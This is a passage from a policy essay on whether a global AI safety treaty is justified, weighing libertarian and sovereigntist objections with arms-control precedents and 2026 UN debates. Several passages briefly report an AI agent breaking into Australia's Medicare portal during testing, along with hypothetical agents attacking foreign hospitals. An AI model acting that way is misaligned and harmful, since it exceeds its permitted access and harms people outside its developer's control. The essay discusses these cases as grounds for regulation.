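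Other countries have some leverage over the United States. American AI companies depend on factories in Taiwan, memory chips from South Korea and chipmaking machines from a Dutch company. The three governments could in principle demand safety rules in return for these exports, but the United States could retaliate more severely than any of them could withstand, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection and the Dutch company needs American parts and customers.

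Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute. The United States, for example, already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones in 1969. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's intrusive inspections have applied largely to regional powers. Great powers would have another reason to refuse inspections of AI used for cyberattacks. Counting missiles doesn't make them less useful, but a cyberweapon loses much of its value when others know how it works.

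Great powers sometimes accept limits when a rival accepts them too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The United States and China have barely begun to do the same for AI. In September 2026 they discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA. If they agreed on limits, they would have most of the means needed to impose them on smaller countries. Until then, a treaty among the remaining states could close havens but would not cover most frontier development.

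## Would global rules threaten liberty more than they protect it?

An agency that could cut off a country's supply of chips, inspect its laboratories and approve attacks on its data centres would have great power over people who had done nothing dangerous. Libertarians want governments to use force for only a few purposes, chiefly to protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Some of them fear such an agency more than they fear AI. Their main arguments concern knowledge, power, exit, capture and speech.

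The threat to liberty depends largely on how much of AI a treaty would cover. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (2026), an opinion column in The Indian Express, proposes a short list of binding duties. Developers would submit models above a compute threshold to independent tests before deployment. They would also report serious incidents, announce large training runs in advance and show that they can suspend a dangerous system. Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) describes a far broader proposal, which would treat new algorithms as unlawful until their developers show they are harmless.

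A high compute threshold would affect few sites, whereas requiring a licence for every new algorithm would affect almost everyone who writes software. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, the total was about 22 million. Even if all those chips had been training frontier models, they could have supported only about 140 runs of 160,000 chips at once. Most chips do other work, so the real number of sites would be far smaller.

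### Knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the knowledge that millions of people have about their own needs and circumstances. By the same reasoning, a regulator cannot predict which uses of AI will prove valuable and which harmful. Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, therefore favours "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new AI capabilities without first seeking official approval.

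When new products need approval, cautious officials have reason to reject too many, because people harmed by an approved product complain, while people a rejected product would have helped never learn what they missed. Society also loses whatever developers would have learned from trying. Thierer cites the view that regulation interrupted this learning in American nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He adds that new technology often solves the problems of older technology, so a society that tries to avoid every risk may end up less safe.

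However, people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Suppose that 100 experiments bring a benefit of $1 million each, and one of them also does $20 million of damage. Society gains $80 million overall and learns which experiment to avoid. If the damage were $20 billion, society would lose $19.9 billion overall, and the lesson would hardly justify that loss.

The victims may also never have agreed to the experiment. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. On this principle, society may clearly restrict people from running agents that may break into foreign hospitals. Mill opposed banning poisons, because they have useful as well as criminal purposes, but he would have let the state require sellers to record the buyer, the quantity and the stated purpose. A register of large AI clusters would work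 in much the same way. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without undermining competition.

Even Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a state that does little more than protect people from force and fraud, allowed it to forbid some acts because they are too risky to others. He thought the people a ban makes safer should often compensate those it disadvantages. For instance, they should compensate an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, because driving is a normal part of life. He didn't extend this right to compensation to someone forbidden to use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, a case much closer to training a frontier model. But Nozick admitted that he had no principled way to say how much risk is too much.

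Thierer accepts part of this reply. He writes that autonomous weapons may require some precautionary regulation. In an earlier draft of *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he called precaution most justifiable when harm is, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He had already conceded on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2020) that genuine existential threats would still need "hard law", meaning binding rules. He and the supporters of a treaty therefore disagree mainly about which AI work is dangerous enough to need binding rules.

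Accident records could help settle this. If serious accidents usually follow smaller ones that developers notice and correct, trial and error is a reasonable default even for frontier models. The breaches of 2026 partly fit that pattern, since the known damage was modest and OpenAI later found ways to make such attacks much rarer. But the developers discovered some of the breaches only weeks or months later, and they could not learn from them until then. Better tests would also help. If tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, officials can only guess which models to license, as Hayek would expect, and companies can only guess which are safe to release.

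### Power

People feared world government long before AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a league of free states to end war but rejected a single state that would absorb them all. He feared that such a "universal monarchy" would become despotic, and that its laws would weaken as its territory grew until it collapsed into anarchy. He expected lasting peace to rest on balance and vigorous competition among the powers.

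The economist Bryan Caplan offers a reason why a world tyranny might last. On the blog Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To survive, such a regime needs each new leader to be as committed as the last. But while free countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice because it would have no rivals.

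On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He worried that exaggerated fears of catastrophe might persuade people to create one, though he also said he had never lost a night's sleep over this.

In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He gives the risk over a century as 37 per cent, but that is the chance that democracy survives (0.99 to the hundredth power). The risk of dictatorship is 63 per cent, which strengthens his point. At an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent.

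Libertarians can also quote Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis is a leading argument for global control. Bostrom imagines a world in which almost anyone could cause mass death and, to prevent this, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officers can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

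Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and describes building it for emergencies as "turnkey totalitarianism". He also warns that political progress might end if an extreme ideology captured a world government, because nobody could try an alternative. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Thierer thinks they don't, partly because scientists under constant observation might also avoid research that makes the world safer.

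A treaty on frontier training would involve much less surveillance than Bostrom's freedom tags. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay critical of Bostrom, points out that the tags are meant for a technology that individuals could use with ordinary materials. Inspectors can find a building with 160,000 chips without watching anyone at home. They would need access to data centres and records, but no army, taxes or general police powers.

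Kant's warning also applies less to a treaty that countries join freely. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), connects Kant's fear of despotism with a world federation created by coercion. Somin accepts limited agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, but warns that strong global institutions could in effect become a world state.

Uncontrolled AI could itself lead to tyranny. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A government that could replace them with AI systems would need much less cooperation from its people. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession. Capable AI might help a ruler win wars, crush resistance and keep his policies in force after his death. Caplan's own argument therefore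 gives some reason to stop any government or company from gaining a decisive lead in AI. But a treaty run by the two leading powers might instead protect their lead.

The history of international bodies gives evidence for both sides. The International Atomic Energy Agency has never governed anyone since it was founded in 1957. The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with authority over only two industries, but it grew into the European Union, whose law overrides national law in many fields. One difference is that the Community could give binding orders to companies from the start. An AI agency with that power would deserve closer watching than one that only inspects and reports. Still, the Union's members agreed to each new treaty, and Britain was able to leave.

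### Exit

Libertarians fear that a universal AI rule would leave no refuge for researchers whose governments wrongly restrict their work. After the Roman Inquisition banned Galileo's works, for example, a printer in Leiden published his last major book in 1638. If the Inquisition's authority had extended to the Dutch Republic, the book might never have appeared.

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Tiebout gave an economic account of the value of choice between governments. People can choose among towns with different taxes and services, much as shoppers choose among goods, and their choices show what they want from government. As *Tiebout Model* notes, Tiebout called this an "extreme model" because it assumes that people move freely, know what every town offers and do not depend on local jobs.

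Somin applies a similar idea to countries in his essay for the Cato Institute. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. But someone who emigrates gets a different government, and so has good reason to choose carefully. Governments also compete for businesses and workers, which discourages bad policies, and they can copy one another's successes. If every country had the same mistaken AI rule, no country could show the others the benefits of a different one.

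Tiebout's model also assumes that one town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. He accepted that towns may need some form of integration where such effects are large. A global AI disaster would be an extreme case of such effects. A country of two million people has about one four-thousandth of the world's population. If a disaster harmed people everywhere equally, the country could expect to gain from hosting a dangerous project even if the expected harm to the world were almost 4,000 times the country's benefit. Competition between countries would then reward recklessness, and people elsewhere could not escape the harm by moving.

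The argument from exit is much stronger when the harm stays within the country that permits it. Countries can try different rules for AI in schools, courts or medicine, and people can leave the places that choose badly. Similarly, Somin opposes a worldwide minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies because it would suppress useful competition, but he approves of the Montreal Protocol because it serves a common interest. Incident reports that recorded where victims lived could help governments tell which AI harms cross borders. If nearly all the victims of some kind of failure lived in the country that permitted it, there would be little reason for a global rule.

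Even a rule against global dangers could be a mistake, and the mistake would be harder to notice if every country joined. Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by allowing supervised exceptions, as the US–China draft does.

### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with much to gain will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. Large AI developers could also afford rules that would ruin a smaller rival. If mandatory tests cost $20 million per model, they would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion training programme but triple the cost of a $10 million one.

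The EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, offers some evidence that rules can favour large companies, at least for a time, even when they are not written to do so. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. Concentration in that market rose by about 17 per cent, because websites were more likely to drop the smaller suppliers.

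Suspicion of regulatory capture grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The Indian Express column says some observers think such companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, but it argues that the case for regulation does not depend on executives' motives. This is a fair defence of having rules, but the companies' interests could still influence what the rules require.

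A high spending threshold would largely keep the rules from shutting out smaller companies. A start-up that spends $10 million would be exempt, and one that can raise $2 billion can pay for the tests. A few American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so leaving AI unregulated doesn't guarantee open competition.

A limit on training could entrench the leading companies much more than a testing requirement would. The US–China draft restricts new training but not the use of existing models, so owners of the strongest models could have kept their customers without fear of a better rival. Governments could offset this advantage by taxing the extra profits or requiring the owners to offer access on fair terms.

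Lobbying records would show more about the companies' intentions than their speeches do. A leading developer that supports inspections of its own internal research accepts a real burden, but if it supports licences that open-weight developers could never obtain, the suspicion that it wants to keep out competitors is more plausible. After a rule takes effect, regulators could also count how many new companies train models above the threshold.

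### Speech and open publication

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that a global agreement limiting what AI systems can do might also limit speech and access to knowledge. They ask what would happen if other governments pressed the United States to give up some of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. People within a single country already disagree about how a safe or fair model should behave, so a worldwide standard would impose some people's values on everyone else. McBride and Thierer also warn that authoritarian governments could use such agreements to weaken international norms, as they believe Russia and China have done for the internet.

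The US–China draft's ban on teaching or publishing some AI research is a good reason to worry about liberty. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protection of individual rights. American researchers could therefore challenge a publication ban in court, but people in many other countries could not.

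Freedom of speech has never covered everything people can do with words or code. Mill thought that anyone should be free to write in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. In 2001 an American appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did, not at the ideas it expressed.

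Limits on training compute are easiest to defend on grounds of liberty, because they restrict an industrial process and leave people free to say what they like. Limits on open-weight models are harder to judge. Researchers study published weights and build on them, but others can use the same weights to attack computer networks. A general ban on publishing AI research would restrict ideas directly, so it would need the strongest justification.

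Such a ban may also fail. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case within months, after similar information appeared elsewhere. If other researchers would soon rediscover or republish a dangerous method, suppressing it restricts freedom and delays its spread only briefly.

Governments could test how much danger publishing open-weight models adds by repeating the laboratory trial of novices with newer models. The original trial gives little support for banning the publication of mid-2025 models, but a large effect from a newer model would be a much better reason to restrict that model's publication.

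### Keeping a narrow rule narrow

Most of these replies assume that a treaty covers only a few large projects, which technical progress makes harder to guarantee. McBride and Thierer observed in 2025 that the high cost of training was "changing rapidly". As algorithms improve, a treaty must keep lowering its thresholds to remain equally strict, until inspectors need to know what people do with ordinary computers. The arguments from knowledge and exit would then be far stronger, because officials would be judging many harmless uses and nobody could move to a country with different rules. The agency's monitoring would also be closer to the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

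Drafters could try to prevent this by forbidding the agency to inspect any site that uses less than one megawatt, and by making the treaty expire unless national parliaments renew it. Somin warns that constitutional limits of this kind often give way in a crisis, so these safeguards might fail when people most need them.

If the treaty's lower limit stayed fixed, dangerous training would eventually fall below it. A frontier run that takes 225 megawatts today would need less than one megawatt after about five years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year (225 divided by 3⁵ is about 0.9), and sooner if chips also became more efficient. Someone who fears both AI and global government could reasonably support the treaty for those years, to give researchers time to develop better defences, and oppose extending it to smaller machines.

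## Why should a state accept limits on its own AI policy?

A sovereigntist may want strict control over AI developers, provided the country's own government exercises it, whereas a libertarian worries about any government having too much power over them. Sovereigntists' main objections to an AI treaty are that voters cannot remove an international body, that rivals will cheat, that the countries already ahead will write rules that keep them there, and that powerful states will decide which countries count as uncontrolled.

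### Consent and accountability

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported that he was repeating what President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier. Kratsios held this position before that summer's breaches. In February, he rejected global governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

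His argument was partly democratic. He said that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (Yeni Şafak, *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). He also said that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. He thought international bodies should share good practice so that countries can build their own expertise (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

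Voters would have little control over an international body that writes rules by itself, which is a strong argument against such a body. Americans who dislike a federal rule can elect a new Congress. If a council of 15 states had made the rule, they could replace only the government that casts one of the 15 votes. Under the US–China draft, voters in every other member country would have no say when the two powers changed a threshold.

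But representatives can also legislate for their people by ratifying a treaty. The classic authority is the Wimbledon case. In March 1921 Germany stopped the British steamship Wimbledon, which was carrying munitions to Danzig for Poland, from using the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that letting the ship through would violate its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it, and in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. The judges accepted that the treaty restricted Germany's sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

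The case is an awkward precedent for arguments based on consent, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under the threat of renewed war. Today a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Two of the dissenting judges, Dionisio Anzilotti and Max Huber, also thought that courts should not read an unclear treaty as limiting a state's right to protect its security. An AI treaty that didn't mention military projects would invite the same argument, so drafters would have to say expressly whether the limits cover such projects.

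American voters would keep some control over a treaty. Two thirds of the senators present must approve it. Congress can later pass a conflicting statute, which American courts will apply even though the United States would then be in breach of international law. The country can also withdraw if the treaty allows it. But each of these powers makes American promises less reliable to other states, so a treaty can't fully assure those states while leaving American voters completely free to change their minds.

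The accountability problem is harder when the rules change after ratification, as compute thresholds would have to. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, a two-thirds majority of the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. The US Senate approved the protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to none. In 2006, however, an American appeals court held that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. The court was concerned, among other things, that treating them as law might mean Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body.

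The main treaty on safety at sea uses a milder procedure. Technical amendments normally take effect unless enough parties object by a deadline, and a party that objects is not bound. If an AI treaty used the same procedure, a national parliament could reject any new threshold, but a leading power could also object in order to keep the old, laxer one.

Responding to similar remarks by Kratsios in September 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, rejected the idea that the UN is taking over regulation. He said in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that regulation stays in sovereign jurisdictions and the UN provides platforms for cooperation. His description fits the two bodies the General Assembly created in 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, because neither can give orders. It would not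 fit an agency that could inspect laboratories and lower thresholds.

Harm from abroad can also weaken self-government. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticizes Kratsios for not explaining how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad engineered with AI. Australia has already faced a much milder version of this problem. Its voters had no influence over how OpenAI tested the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and they cannot remove the American officials who could have required more care.

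Australia's only legal complaint would probably be that the American government had failed in its duty of due diligence. But Kratsios objects to a global regulator because people would live with decisions made by officials they cannot remove, and unregulated development in another country puts them in the same position. His principle therefore supports national control over AI whose effects stay within one country, but is less useful for AI whose effects cross borders.

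Consent also can't justify pressure on a state that refuses to join. Suppose the chip exporters adopt a safety treaty, a small country's parliament votes against it, and the exporters stop selling to that country. Its people are then harmed by a rule that their representatives rejected. Refusing to sell is usually lawful. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless it has promised to, and that the American trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervention. But if every supplier of an essential good acts together, the small country has little real choice, and if it eventually signs, its signature is weak evidence that it agrees.

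The treaty's members would have to justify such pressure by the danger that the country's AI development poses to others, which is harder than showing that a member has broken its promise. That danger could justify withholding chips from a country that hosts reckless training runs, but not from one that rejects the treaty and has no large laboratories.

### Whether rivals would cheat

In a January 2025 essay for the legal website Lawfare, McBride and Thierer argue that it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands" with a binding agreement. They believe that AI will bring large economic and military advantages and that the United States is the clear leader. They expect that if it accepted limits, other countries would use the time to catch up or overtake it.

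One objection to a treaty is that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that illiberal states will never really be bound. Another is that nobody could check compliance. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and bulky equipment, whereas an inspector of AI would need deep access to models, data and code. Governments and companies would probably refuse that access because they compete with each other and the technology matters for national security.

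How hard a treaty is to inspect depends on what it limits. Inspectors would need the access that McBride and Thierer describe if an agreement required models to be fair or safe. They could check a limit on very large training runs mainly by finding the chips and accounting for their use, and a site big enough for a frontier run would be hard to hide. McBride and Thierer's objection is much stronger against limits on research, because a few people with ordinary hardware could evade them.

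A simple calculation shows how good verification has to be. Let q be the chance that the rival cheats and d the chance that others detect it in time. If both sides keep the agreement, each gains B from lower risk. If the rival cheats undetected, the honest side loses L. If others detect the cheating in time, assume the honest side resumes its own work and is no worse off than without a treaty. Joining is then worthwhile on average if:

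(1 − q)B > q(1 − d)L

The table supposes that undetected cheating costs five times as much as mutual restraint gains.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Detection needed for joining to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 25% | More than 40% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
| 90% | More than 98% |

A government that thinks its rival will almost certainly cheat needs nearly perfect inspections, which available methods may not provide, but it can accept much weaker ones if it thinks cheating is fairly unlikely. Good verification also makes cheating less attractive, so q falls as d rises. The result also depends on L. If AI advances so quickly that a few months of secret work would give the cheater lasting dominance, L is enormous and few verification systems would be good enough.

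The history of arms control partly supports McBride and Thierer. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the two sides kept the agreement for years while inspectors were present. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

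McBride and Thierer's claim that treaties never bind illiberal countries is less persuasive. They mention that China refused to sign a non-binding text on military AI. But weeks after their essay appeared, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit and the United States refused.

A treaty can also protect the United States from being bound alone if it takes effect only after named countries have ratified it. The drawback is that any one of those countries can keep the treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 particular states. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and it is still not in force.

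In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the assumption that fewer safety rules make a country stronger. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice." Governments that hold it give up safeguards because they think any delay will help an adversary. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, and asks whether deregulation would give them the security its supporters expect. He thinks the case for deregulation rests on three false assumptions.

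The first is that a faster country will keep its lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which shows that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up this quickly, a permanent loss of safety brings only a brief advantage. However, the gap is in test results, and a small gap there can hide a larger one in the work that models can do. Rapid catching up also strengthens one of McBride and Thierer's points, because a country that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

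The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites research that found environmental law generally had small effects on competitiveness. He overstates the effect of environmental standards when he says they "created Tesla and BYD", since both companies also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. Even if testing requirements cost little, a legal limit on training could cost a leading developer a great deal.

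The third assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to make countries less safe, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Each country's rush would then endanger every country, including the winner. The breaches of 2026 offer some support for his concern about cyberattacks, but the later dangers remain conjecture.

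If Abiri is right that good regulation strengthens the country that adopts it, the United States has reason to regulate its own laboratories even if China does nothing. That weakens McBride and Thierer's case for regulatory restraint, but it also weakens the case for a treaty, since a state doesn't need foreign promises to do what already benefits it. A treaty is most needed where safety requires a large sacrifice, such as a long pause in training, because a government may accept that sacrifice only if its rival does too, but a country would also gain the most from cheating in those cases.

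### Rules written by the countries already ahead

Many governments have had little part in writing international rules on AI so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven major international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States took part in all seven.

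Poorer countries have made their complaint at the UN. When the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the governance dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. He called for the "full inclusion of developing countries" and stressed sovereignty, equity and help with building expertise, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Security Council would be a particularly unequal place to make AI rules because, as the Stimson Center points out, its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

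The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why countries might fear a permanent hierarchy. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, could therefore join only as a country without nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, called this system "nuclear apartheid". The recognised powers promised disarmament talks, but the treaty set no deadline for them. The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, yet none of the five recognised powers has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 countries adopted another treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

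The US–China draft for AI would create a similar divide, because it limits new training but not the use of existing models. A country without a strong model would have to rely on foreign companies while the limits lasted.

But the leaders also benefit from having no treaty. Most countries couldn't afford to train a frontier model even if no law forbade it. Such a country would give up little in the next few years by accepting a limit, and would gain some protection from accidents in foreign laboratories. Its main sacrifice would be the option to train a frontier model later, when doing so may be much cheaper.

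The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used few ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to phase them out. A similar delay would be a poor way to make an AI treaty fairer, because a training run that is too dangerous for California is also too dangerous for a poor country, and allowing it there would create the gap the treaty was supposed to close. A fair treaty would have to offer poorer countries money, access to existing models and a share of the votes. The nuclear precedent suggests that countries should insist on receiving these benefits when the limits take effect, since a promise of later equality is hard to enforce.

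In late November 2026, access to AI was at the centre of a dispute in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. Russia proposed a resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI and supported the scientific panel and the dialogue. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, the resolution also opposed the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies and called for wider access for developing countries.

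The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure is probably correct because it brings the total to 183 countries, and 183 and 184 countries took part in two other votes at the same session. The lower figure would bring the total to only 178.

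Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar voted in favour. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-sponsors. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the EU's members all objected to the text and apparently voted against it too.

EconoTimes reports quite different reasons for opposing it. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and Britain said it lacked consensus. The EU thought it would influence a separate UN process before proper discussions began. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to take part meaningfully in the next dialogue.

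The vote on the Russian draft is a poor measure of support for binding rules. Norway led the appeal for a new international institution in September but voted against the draft. India and Qatar voted for it days after joining the American-led declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. They may see no conflict between buying American chips and wanting more influence at the UN. The draft would not have bound any state, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. It also still needed a vote of the full Assembly in December.

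An earlier Chinese resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI had much broader support, with 140 countries backing it in July 2024, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Countries can evidently agree widely on access, but an AI treaty would also have to impose limits, and neither resolution showed how many governments would accept them.

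### Who decides which country is uncontrolled

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and tighter controls on the export of advanced AI technology to China. Both leading powers treated such warnings as useful to the other. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, wrote that Amodei wanted to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that Trump called the danger a "hoax" and suggested that China might be among those who benefited from such criticism. At the UN, Trump said that whoever wins in superintelligence wins.

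A powerful state can abuse any treaty aimed at "uncontrolled" jurisdictions by applying that label to a competitor. Export controls that it presents as safety measures may mainly protect its lead in AI. A government that suspects this will resist even a rule that would make its own people safer.

China officially supports the UN while strongly defending national choice. In the Security Council on 23 September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, and that forcing countries to take sides would slow progress. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with more influence for developing countries. He also promoted China's initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China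 Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him complaining that "certain major Powers" were trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly.

In the speech as Xinhua reported it, Fu called for a global framework based on broad consensus but did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. A consensus requirement would in practice let China block terms it disliked. China has not agreed to slow down either. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that one concern or another should not hold it back, according to South China Morning Post reporting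 relayed in Faisal (2026), *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao is an adviser, so his words are weaker evidence of policy than the ministry's.

Beijing takes some of the risks seriously. Mint reported that China's internet regulator has warned in an updated safety framework that AI could develop beyond people's ability to control it. China also has binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. A critic could still call Chinese AI development uncontrolled if these rules do little to restrain dangerous work inside a laboratory.

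Russia agrees with the United States that national governments should control AI. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should set their own controls on AI and that international dialogue should be among governments and proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Russia's later resolution excluded military AI, and its representative has said he sees no reason for more limits on it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). In 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN committee's draft on military AI, which called for voluntary cooperation and received 165 votes in favor, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

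Independent inspectors could reduce the bias in a state's judgements about AI development elsewhere. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had hidden chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An American-led search after the invasion essentially confirmed both findings. The inspectors' judgement was better than the US government's, but it didn't prevent the war.

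The US–China draft would give much of the inspecting to the two countries with the most reason to suspect each other. A smaller state accused of secret AI training would have more reason to accept an inspection if the inspectors answered to a wider group of governments and had to publish their reasons.

A fair body would also judge every country by the same questions. Does its law require developers to test dangerous agents before using them internally, and to report serious incidents? Can its government stop a project, and has it shown that it will? The countries accusing others might do poorly themselves. At the Security Council, Kratsios said that the American government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing, set up clearing houses for software vulnerabilities and clarified how existing criminal law applies to AI. None of these measures, as he described them, requires laboratories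 to test their agents before internal use, where the breaches of 2026 began.

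## Could measures short of a universal treaty be enough?

Even a grave danger doesn't justify binding rules if milder measures would contain it with fewer drawbacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can involve long negotiations.

The main alternatives to a universal treaty are promises by companies, national laws with effects abroad, an understanding between the United States and China, threats to sabotage a rival's project, and better defences. Whether any of these is enough depends on whether it affects holdouts, whether outsiders can check it, whether it survives competition, and how soon it could work.

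### Which problems need common rules

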